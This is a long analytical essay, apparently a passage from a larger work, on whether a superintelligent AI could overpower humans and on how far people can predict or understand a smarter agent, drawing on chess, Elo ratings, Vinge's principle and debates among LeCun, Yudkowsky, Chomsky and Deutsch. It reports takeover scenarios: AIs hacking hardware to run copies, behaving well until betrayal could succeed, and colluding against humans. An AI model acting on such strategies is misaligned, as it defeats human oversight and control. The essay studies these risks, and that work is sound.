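LeCun's favourite evidence against AI takeover is that the smartest people are seldom in charge and mostly don't want to be. Billy Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist* reproduces a 2024 interview in which LeCun said this. Perrigo, a journalist, replied that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun said this urge comes from being a social species, and that orangutans, which are not social, have no use for it. "That's why humans are the dominant species, not orangutans," Perrigo answered. The exchange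 supports LeCun on one point, that intelligence without drive doesn't lead to domination. Ngo agrees, and credits human success partly to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that intelligence would bring power even to those who want it. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and if it means skill with abstract concepts, physicists should be running the world. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

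Intelligence and power are only weakly linked among humans, but differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most, but hardly anyone of average height gets into the league. The weak link among humans may likewise be poor evidence of what a very large gap in intelligence would do.

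Intelligence also seems, as Patel accepts, to do more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than one AI to outthink the world. A reader replied that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI could themselves act as a group, each with a physicist's understanding and a politician's social skill. If they did, their power would be more comparable to a country's than to a single inventor's.

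### Bodies, allies and copies

In 2003 a grizzly bear killed Timothy Treadwell, an activist who had spent thirteen summers living among bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put up electric fences. Carlsmith recounts the story partly as a warning against assuming that another species shares one's feelings. It also illustrates how little one person's intelligence protects them from a bear without equipment that other people have invented and made.

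AI similarly depends on people for its equipment. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI observed that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that got rid of people would therefore soon run out of electricity and working computers. One reader expected capable robots to arrive soon and suggested banning them so that computers would still depend on people.

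But an agent that lacks strength may be able to get help from others. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, too few to defeat the Aztec Empire alone. He won because tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought on his side, and because smallpox killed many of the defenders. Humanity is divided too, and a reader of Ngo's essay expected people to enlist AIs in their conflicts with each other, and to give those AIs more resources and fewer constraints than they otherwise would.

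AIs could also increase their numbers by copying themselves, whereas Ngo's time traveller can be in only one place at a time. Running an AI takes far less computing power than training it, so a superintelligence with internet access and goals of its own could buy or hack enough hardware to run thousands of copies.

People can make it harder for more intelligent AIs to gain power over them. Kraus suggests tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheap AI monitors that read what other models write. LeCun told Perrigo that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, as police do with criminals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to steer any of these AIs well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that they might collude. So LeCun's defence works only if developers can shape what AIs want.

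### Gorillas did not design humans

Gorillas had no say in how human minds developed, whereas people design AI systems, decide how to train them and choose which ones to release. Much of the public argument about extinction is over how much that difference matters. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk and compared optimists' reasoning with pessimists'. About 40% of the basic disagreements over existential risk were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. They describe the central dispute as "Design versus Emergence", meaning whether AI's makers can anticipate and control its behaviour or whether its abilities and failures exceed human foresight. Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, but the same split appears in the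 books and essays on AI risk.

Kraus points out that no engineer oversaw human evolution or paused it to run tests and make changes. AI companies can do this with their systems, and they also have to obey laws and sell useful products. These differences seem the best reason to doubt that AI would have the power over humans that humans have over gorillas.

The advantage lasts only as long as developers can tell when something has gone wrong. If slightly weaker AIs keep trying to deceive their supervisors, Ngo writes, people will have clear evidence about what stronger ones would do. But an AI might realise that betrayal is possible and, at the same time, that it would fail for now. It would then behave well until it expected to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares sharply distinguish AIs weak enough to study safely from the first one that could kill everyone, and they don't expect methods tested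 on the weaker ones to work on the stronger. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the difference should be so sharp. Developers will have many chances to learn from failures that people survive if AI improves gradually, but they may have none if it improves in a sudden jump.

### How far ahead AI could get

Whether the improvement is sudden depends partly on what happens once AIs do most of the research on AI. Ngo asks whether raising an AI's intelligence by some amount δ would raise that of the best successor it can build by more or less than δ. Suppose that each gain leads to a further gain r times as large. The total is then

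δ + rδ + r²δ + … = δ / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If r is 0.5, the total gain is twice the original gain, and if r is 0.9, it is ten times the original. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of self-improving AIs quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, one reason is that good ideas get harder to find, as they have in drug and agricultural research. Another is that a single bottleneck could stop the whole process. Even if returns diminish slowly, the effect adds up over many rounds of self-improvement, so r in the formula keeps falling. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis against such criticisms with philosophical and empirical arguments.

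The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI will suddenly take off, and has argued about this with Yudkowsky since their 2008 online debate, which they later published as a book. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he discussed his view that firms are already "superintelligences" and improve only slowly, so people should start with a very low expectation of a sudden takeoff. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also said that even the intelligence of insects lies largely in doing many small things robustly. If AI is like that, it will have to improve at many separate skills, and no single discovery will put one system far ahead. The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because an AI company can retrain its models, but a firm can't redesign its employees' brains.

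These objections concern how large AI's lead could become and how fast. Even if they are right, a lead could still bring power, and an r of 0.9 would still turn a small advantage into a big one. But speed affects the outcome. Ngo expects people to find it much easier to agree on a response if AI passes human level over decades instead of weeks.

Each gain in intelligence might also bring a smaller gain in power than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to replace many experiments with simulations and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

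### Mothers, advisers and the rabies virus

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that the only example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. According to Fortune, he wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it will protect people even when it is far more capable than they are. TechCentral.ie reports that he has kept repeating the idea, and quotes him as saying that people need AI mothers, not AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". Its columnist calls the metaphor sexist for treating care as a feminine quality.

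However, LeCun wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves, and that most people have no problem leading such a group. This is a fair counterexample, but conditions favour the leader because the gap in intelligence is small, the law usually backs the leader, and ambitious advisers watch each other. Even so, advisers sometimes take over. In 751 Pepin, the Frankish king's chief minister, deposed the king and took the throne.

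The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it can make a dog bite. To control a more intelligent creature, something less intelligent needs a way to influence its behavior, such as a salary, a law, a baby's cry or a chemical effect on the brain. Unlike most weaker parties, people can try to build such an influence into AI before it becomes more capable than they are.

A baby has real but limited power over its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and which doctor it sees. She looks after it because evolution favoured mothers whose children survived, and even so some parents neglect their children. AI has no such evolutionary history, so developers would have to instil that kind of care through training and then find out whether it was genuine. If they succeeded, people might be safe and well looked after, but the AI would make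 the important decisions.

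## Predicting an agent that is smarter than the predictor

Anyone who leaves important decisions to a more capable mind has good reason to want to predict what it will do. A short argument shows that they can't do this exactly, but they can still predict a good deal, often including the result.

### Why nobody can name all of a stronger player's moves

If another chess player is stronger than you, there must be positions in which you can't predict their move. If you could predict it in every position, you could play the same moves yourself and get the same results, so the other player wouldn't be stronger than you.

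Vinge's principle is the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website where Yudkowsky wrote about AI, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Vernor Vinge, who wrote the 1993 essay on the singularity, had met the problem when writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his memory of trying something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

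The argument rules out only a perfect record of predictions. If the world champion is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. You can also give probabilities. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance, your probabilities will be perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because they don't distinguish likely moves from unlikely ones.

Guessing most of a stronger player's moves correctly would not make you nearly as strong. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had the chess program Stockfish play against itself at the level of someone just past beginner, and let a full-strength version choose a few of White's moves. One well-timed intervention per game raised White's average score from 0.515 to 0.705, counting a draw as half a win, and two raised it to 0.822. Five interventions at random moments raised it only to 0.585. Because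 a few moves decide the game, two players can choose the same move on nearly every turn and still differ greatly in strength.

A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and at one position a minute a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The article's argument applies to predictors who have to answer in time and without the machine's help. AI developers, however, can run a copy of a model in a test and record what it does, which nobody could do with Kasparov. How well the test predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere depends on how closely the two situations match and whether the model can tell them apart.

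### More certain of the result than of the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers his belief that Kasparov is a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would have guessed the same next move for either of them in any position. He could still make a testable prediction from his belief, that Kasparov would win. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict a single turn, but you can be confident that you'll arrive.

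Chess ratings put numbers on this confidence. In the Elo system, a player who is d points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

a formula that clubs and federations use widely and that appears in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and E is about 0.99. Doubling the lead cuts the weaker player's expected share of the points from about 9% to about 1%.

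Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared Elo predictions with the results of 1.54 million games. Favourites with a rating lead of 400 points scored 88.2%, slightly less than predicted, while those with leads of 700 to 900 points scored 98% to 100%. The predictions fitted well once Sonas reduced every lead by a sixth. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a table that gives the favourite an expected score of 1.0 for any lead above 735 points.

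Suppose you try to predict the moves instead, and are right half the time. If each guess is independent, your chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Against an even stronger player, you would probably predict fewer moves correctly, but you'd be more certain of losing.

Vingean uncertainty is the combination of being unsure what a smarter agent will do and fairly sure that it will reach its goal. Arbital illustrates it with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's options in that position. You would give the same odds on the next move against either opponent, but you'd expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should lower your estimate of your chances, because it has probably found something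 you missed, whereas if RandomBlue does, you should raise your estimate, because the move is probably bad.

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* were unimpressed. One wrote that nobody can predict a pinball's path either, but it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and that doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another compared the drive to the airport to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. The thermostat is the better comparison because it responds to an open window, much as a driver finds a way round a closed road. If somebody blocked the hole, the pinball would stop somewhere else. One can predict the result without the steps whenever something keeps adjusting its steps to reach that result. Greater intelligence widens the range of obstacles it can get past.

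Vinge's principle also applies to anyone who builds a smarter agent, including an AI that designs its own successor. The builder has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection and find it hard to model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that standard Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows what policy that self will follow, so the theory can't describe trusting a future self without foreseeing its policy. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning run into a different problem, the Löbian obstacle, which makes them inconsistent. The solutions so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those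 that settle for a good enough result.

### Rich domains and air conditioners

Vinge's principle applies in rich domains, which the Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* defines by two conditions. The first is that the possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search through for all the best ones. The second is that people can't easily use the known rules to prove that a given event is impossible. Chess on paper clearly meets the first condition but is much further from meeting the second, since everyone can be sure that a bishop will stay on its own colour. The principle doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because a person who knows the basic strategies already plays it perfectly.

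Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game between physical players besides playing better moves, such as annoying the opponent, drugging them, bribing the referee or moving a piece while nobody is looking. The *rich domain* entry therefore ranks noughts and crosses in the real world as richer than the game of Go on paper.

Extra intelligence also has to be useful in the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* excludes problems that have a single solution and where wrong guesses give no hint of how close they were, such as guessing a long random password. A superintelligence restricted to guessing might do no better than anyone else.

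In a rich domain, people can't hold all of a smarter agent's options in their minds or say exactly what it can and can't do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls such an agent cognitively uncontainable. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

An agent can find strategies that people don't anticipate without being smarter than they are, because it may search where they don't look. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit arranged its transistors into a radio. The algorithm was hardly cleverer than an engineer, but its search wasn't limited by assumptions about what a clock circuit should look like. A stronger agent can also fail to predict a weaker one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al.,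 2020) found that top chess programs were poor at predicting amateurs' moves, and that a program trained on human games did much better. Some of the surprise that AI causes may therefore come from its being different from people rather than smarter.

The strong form of uncontainability involves rules that the observer doesn't know. Arbital's entry on uncontainability gives the example of asking someone from the eleventh century how people a thousand years later might cool a house. They might well suggest running river water over nearby surfaces. If you showed them the blueprint of an air conditioner, they wouldn't recognise it as an answer, because they wouldn't know that a gas cools as it expands or that electricity can drive a compressor. More time to study the blueprint would hardly help, though they could still verify that the machine worked by switching it on and feeling the air. Chess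 is different because the loser knows all the rules and can often see afterwards why a surprising move worked.

It is hard to judge whether people today are in a similar position. One reason to think they are is that people in the tenth century completely failed to foresee what the twentieth could do, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the rules that matter. Human psychology is also still poorly understood, and known ways of exploiting it often came as a surprise. But some parts of the world are now understood so well that chemists can be confident no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The analogy with the past also leaves out the centuries of experiments it took to get from river water to air conditioning, and an AI might need many experiments of its own. So the case for strong uncontainability seems stronger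 when an AI acts by persuading people than when it acts through chemistry.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the same argument to superintelligence in general. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict what specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

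The proof relies on several unstated assumptions. The person has to make the prediction in time to act on it, and without running a copy of the system. Anyone who makes the same decisions as the system has to count as equally smart. The system also has to be better than people at the task in question, so the proof doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. Since the proof starts by supposing that a person predicts every decision correctly, the contradiction shows only that they will get some wrong. It doesn't show how many, or whether those would be the important ones.

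Yampolskiy accepts that people can still use statistics to predict better than chance, and can often foresee the overall outcome. But he also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, which doesn't follow from the proof. People could be safe from an agent whose actions they can't predict if they could show that every action open to it is harmless. A bank, for example, can be sure that a cash machine won't pay out more than its limit without knowing which number a customer will type. In a rich domain, however, nobody can list every action open to the agent, which is a better objection to relying on this approach.

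### Where the smarter side stops winning

Confidence in the result also has limits, because the more intelligent player doesn't always win. Nobody has solved chess, but according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026), the vast majority of games between top engines end in draws. This suggests that perfect play leads to a draw, in which case a superintelligence might only draw against a program that people can already download.

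A weaker player can also win by starting with enough extra material. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program far stronger than any human, has played many handicap games in which it starts without one or more pieces. The project's posts *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) report early matches and a tournament at slow speed. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* ("Super-machine gives a knight, loses to chess grandmaster") reports the result of the Benjamin match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest with a much larger handicap.

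| Human side | Leela's handicap | Speed | Score (human–Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Fast | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Fast | 4.5–9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | Slow | 4.5–3.5 |
| Club players and masters, November 2025 | A rook | Slow | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Its queen, for a knight | Fast | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. The main difference between their matches was that by December Leela was using a network trained for handicap games, so an extra knight helped its opponent less than it had nine months earlier. Xiong was the only one of several grandmasters to win the queen-for-knight contest. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the handicap bots, wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 with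 an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

More time to think helped the humans a great deal. Benjamin was 60 and rated well below Liang, but he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds for every move. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 needs an extra knight for an even match, and a player rated about 2400 needs an extra rook. The people who beat Leela in the Jerusalem tournament also found ways to simplify the position, which gave Leela fewer chances to create problems for them. Even with an extra rook, nobody won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90%.

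*Advanced agent properties* uses a handicap in Go to suggest that an AI could win from a position of great material disadvantage. It proposes that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if given a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. The chess results support the general idea that skill can make up for a lack of material, and for more of it than experts expected. They also show a limit, which the Leela project could estimate because its bots have played over a million games. Nobody has comparable figures for a contest between AI and a government, so we can't use the chess results to estimate how large a head start people would need.

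### Twelve bounces

Some things are unpredictable for everyone. AI Impacts worked through an idealised game of pinball in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm. Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance x apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and they leave in directions that differ by at least 2x/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

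(2L/R) × x = 5x

apart. The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one.

Better instruments extend predictions surprisingly little. An agent that improved its measurements ten-thousandfold, from a thousandth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, could predict fewer than six additional bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents it from improving its measurements much further, however intelligent it is.

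Chaos limits what a superintelligence could foresee more than it limits what it could do. Professional pinball players score most of their points by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp, away from the parts of the board where its path is chaotic. An agent can also watch what happens and correct its course, as the driver does on the way to the airport. Chaos is most a problem for plans that must work far into the future and can't be adjusted along the way.

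### When nobody knows the goal

Predicting the result depends on knowing what the agent wants, as Yudkowsky says of Kasparov. Suppose there is a chance q that your driver wants to take you to the airport, and a chance c that the driver reaches their intended destination. Ignoring lucky accidents, your chance of arriving is qc. If q is 0.6, raising c from 0.91 to 0.99 raises your chance only from about 55% to 59%, and more skill can't raise it above 60%. If the driver wants to go somewhere else, you would be better off with a less skilled one.

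Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written the rule it used to choose moves. Developers train today's AI systems instead of writing such rules, so they have to infer what a system is aiming at. Arbital suggests looking for a simple description of what an agent's past actions have led to, and expecting its future actions to lead to the same results. This works for a thermostat, but an agent that behaved well only while people could stop it would leave the same record as one that would behave well even if they couldn't.

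People can still infer some things about a capable agent whose aims they don't know. Arbital argues that if people found a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could tell that it moved energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures, and Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom also expected competing superintelligences to behave in ways economists could partly predict. His forecast about space assumes large-scale goals, which an AI may not have. Even if the forecast is right, a superintelligence would need to expand for almost any large project, so people would still not know what the project was or whether it had a place for them. Bostrom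 suggested that the people who build a superintelligence could make its future easier to predict by influencing its values.

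## Whether some ideas are beyond any human mind

People who can't predict what a more capable mind will do might still hope to understand its actions afterwards, if it explains them. An explanation can fail because it is too long or comes too fast for people to follow, or because it depends on a concept that no human can form. Much of the argument about the limits of human understanding arises because people have different kinds of failure in mind.

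### Too long to read, or impossible to grasp

Someone who reads 30 pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year will read three million pages in a 50-year career. A ten-million-page proof would be too long for that person even if every page were easy. But four people could divide it between them, a computer could check it, and somebody might find a shorter version.

More time would not enable a chimpanzee to learn calculus, and neither would the help of a thousand other chimpanzees, because they all seem to lack something that calculus requires. If people similarly lacked something needed to understand some of a superintelligence's ideas, they could not learn those ideas, however patiently they studied or the superintelligence explained.

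Not having enough time to learn an idea feels much the same as being unable to learn it, because a student who is lost can't tell which is the problem. The practical effect can also be the same. For an official who has to make a decision by Friday, an idea that takes 200 years to learn is no more useful than one that nobody could ever learn.

### Rats in a prime-number maze

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. Chomsky (2014), in *What is language?*, argues that the brain gives people a limited range of hypotheses to consider, so other ideas must be out of reach or too remote to find in practice. People may not even be able to ask the right questions. He considers this as obvious as the limits of other organs. The gut, for example, has its own nervous system, with 100 million nerve cells in the small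 intestine alone, but nobody expects that system to do anything except run the gut.

Chomsky's favourite example is that rats can learn complicated mazes, but not one based on prime numbers. *Cognitive Capacity*, an essay on his views, describes such a maze as one where a rat has to turn the same way at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh branches, and so on. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) attributes the failure to a missing concept that no amount of training can supply. He adds that abilities and limits have the same source. The genes that give people arms and legs, for example, also prevent them from growing wings.

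Chomsky thinks physics reached a limit of human understanding in the 17th century. Scientists then believed they understood a process only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that reproduced it with parts pushing on other parts. In Newton's theory, the sun pulls on the Earth with nothing in between, an idea Newton himself called a great absurdity. Chomsky argues that scientists never made sense of this and instead lowered their aim from understanding the world to having theories of it that they could understand. However, Einstein's theory of gravity later replaced action at a distance with curved space-time, though that is about as hard to picture.

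The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be thoughts it cannot think. He called this epistemic boundedness. His argument would apply to a superintelligence too, though the thoughts it could not think might differ from the ones we cannot.

Another philosopher, Colin McGinn, gave the most detailed version of the argument in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. He imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it would notice that water boils and wood burns but never find out why.

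McGinn thinks there is an entirely natural explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, but that people can't reach it. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. When they study the brain, they find only objects and processes in space, and the concepts they invent to explain these describe only more objects and processes in space. McGinn says greater intelligence wouldn't help as long as people formed their concepts in the same way. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Fodor sums up McGinn's view by saying that we may simply be "smart in the wrong way".

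If McGinn is right, an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still fail to explain consciousness. A language model trained on human writing may well start with human blind spots, and it would probably have to form concepts in some other way to get past them. McGinn suggests that a mind might think about brains and experiences as people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection.

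### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, believes that humans can understand anything that anyone can explain. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he bases much of his case on the fact that computers can imitate each other. A machine that can perform a small set of basic operations can reproduce the work of any other computer, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation and that the brain is a universal computer of this kind. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove for people as well as for machines.

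The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, there may be things that people can't comprehend but extraterrestrials can, because their brains have specialised parts for it. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that any such part would itself be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device could therefore compute the same signals and send them to a brain that lacked the part. He even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron, though he thinks doing so would be deeply immoral.

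Deutsch and Chomsky disagree less than they appear to. Deutsch sets aside all limits of speed and memory, while Chomsky counts an idea as a mystery even if it is only too remote to reach in practice. Deutsch also accepts that an ape would need a different program to understand physics. He thinks the human program is general enough for us to understand anything, but this doesn't follow from the brain being a universal computer. A laptop is also a universal computer, and it can't explain anything without the right software.

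### Carrying out steps without understanding them

A person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion sums for each word or part of a word it writes. Working day and night at one sum a second, a person who knew no Finnish would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word of a reply in Finnish, and would still not know the language after finishing the whole reply.

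This is a slow version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rule book. In the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, contributors use the same thought experiment against Deutsch. One writes that as a small child they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but would have had no idea what it was for. If they had forgotten a rule, they could not have worked it out again and might not have noticed it was missing. Both failures are good signs that someone is carrying out a procedure without understanding it.

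Deutsch himself separates computing from understanding. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, people could still write it down as f(x) and understand its properties. If the two abilities are separate, people may also be able to compute things they can't understand, so a brain's ability to run any program is weak evidence that its owner can understand any idea.

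Deutsch could answer that he means a brain with extra hardware built in, not a clerk with a notebook. The contributor who remembered childhood logic accepts this, and thinks a gradually enlarged mind could come to understand anything but couldn't explain what it had learned to the person it used to be. So Deutsch may be right about what people could become, but that doesn't help people who have to judge an AI's work with the brains they have now.

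### Better tools and true theories that nobody grasps

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) object in *The end of science?* that arguments for a limit on human understanding usually consider a single brain working without help. People have been extending their minds with tools for thousands of years. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and X-rays, which are invisible to the naked eye, into pictures. Writing, mathematics and computers similarly extend what people can think about, and people can combine such tools in endless ways. Nobody could model the climate in their head, but scientists can do it with computers. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists found the Higgs boson, but according to Boudry and colleagues, the scientific community as a whole does.

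In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because human brains had evolved for slow-moving objects in weak gravity. They would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since. This counts against inferring a limit on human understanding from evolution alone. But examples of success can include only ideas that people were able to form. If there are ideas people cannot form, they would probably not know what they had missed.

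McGinn's opponents also accuse him of confusing two meanings of "understand". *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes having a true theory from being able to grasp it.

| | People grasp the theory | People don't grasp the theory |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | The Earth goes round the sun | Quantum superposition, perhaps |
| The theory is false, or people have none | Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

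Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows at most that people could not grasp the true theory of consciousness, which doesn't prevent them from finding it. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions even though it baffles them. This objection is a little unfair to McGinn, who also argued in his 1989 paper that the way people form concepts would never lead them to the theory. A better reason for doubting that argument is that physicists have already used mathematics to reach concepts very unlike anything they perceive. Vlerick and Boudry accept that they haven't shown that nothing is beyond human minds.

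Even if they are right about McGinn, people could still be unable to follow a superintelligence. If an AI gave people a true theory that nobody could grasp, they would be in the top right-hand corner of the table. They could use the theory and test its predictions, but would not know why it was right or be able to build on its ideas.

Boudry and colleagues are also optimistic about grasping strange theories. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, but an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before doing the calculation. Understanding one difficult idea can also help people understand another. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to planets in orbit. If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort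 than the last. That seems the better guess for a field's leading experts, but the effort required may be enough to stop everyone else.

### What makes a result teachable

You can add up the numbers from 1 to 100 by doing 99 additions, or you can notice that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make 50 pairs that each add up to 101, which gives 5,050. The second method is shorter, shows why the answer is right, and works for other lists. Teaching relies on finding such shortcuts.

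People can hold only a handful of new things in mind at once, but they can group them. Suppose that each idea in an argument combines five simpler ones, each of which combines five simpler ones still. After ten layers, the argument contains

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

basic steps, yet a reader never has to consider more than five things together. Without such groups, the reader would face nearly ten million steps in a row. At ten seconds each, checking them would take more than 13 working years, and all the reader could say at the end would be that no step had failed.

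Some things have no short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs that are at least ten bits shorter. So fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits.

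The world is far more orderly than coin tosses, which is why science works. An engineer can predict how a gas will expand without tracking its molecules. Whether a superintelligence's most useful ideas would be equally orderly is an open question. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, attempts to answer it with physics. Li, a researcher at the technology company ByteDance, starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A mind that can use power P therefore has a limit on how complex a change it can process as a single meaningful step in time Δt:

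B ≈ P Δt / (k_B T ln 2).

Li calls the set of changes within this limit the mind's *intelligence horizon*. To understand a superintelligence's move, people would have to break it into steps that each fall within their own B. If no such breakdown exists, they can see that the move worked but can never know why.

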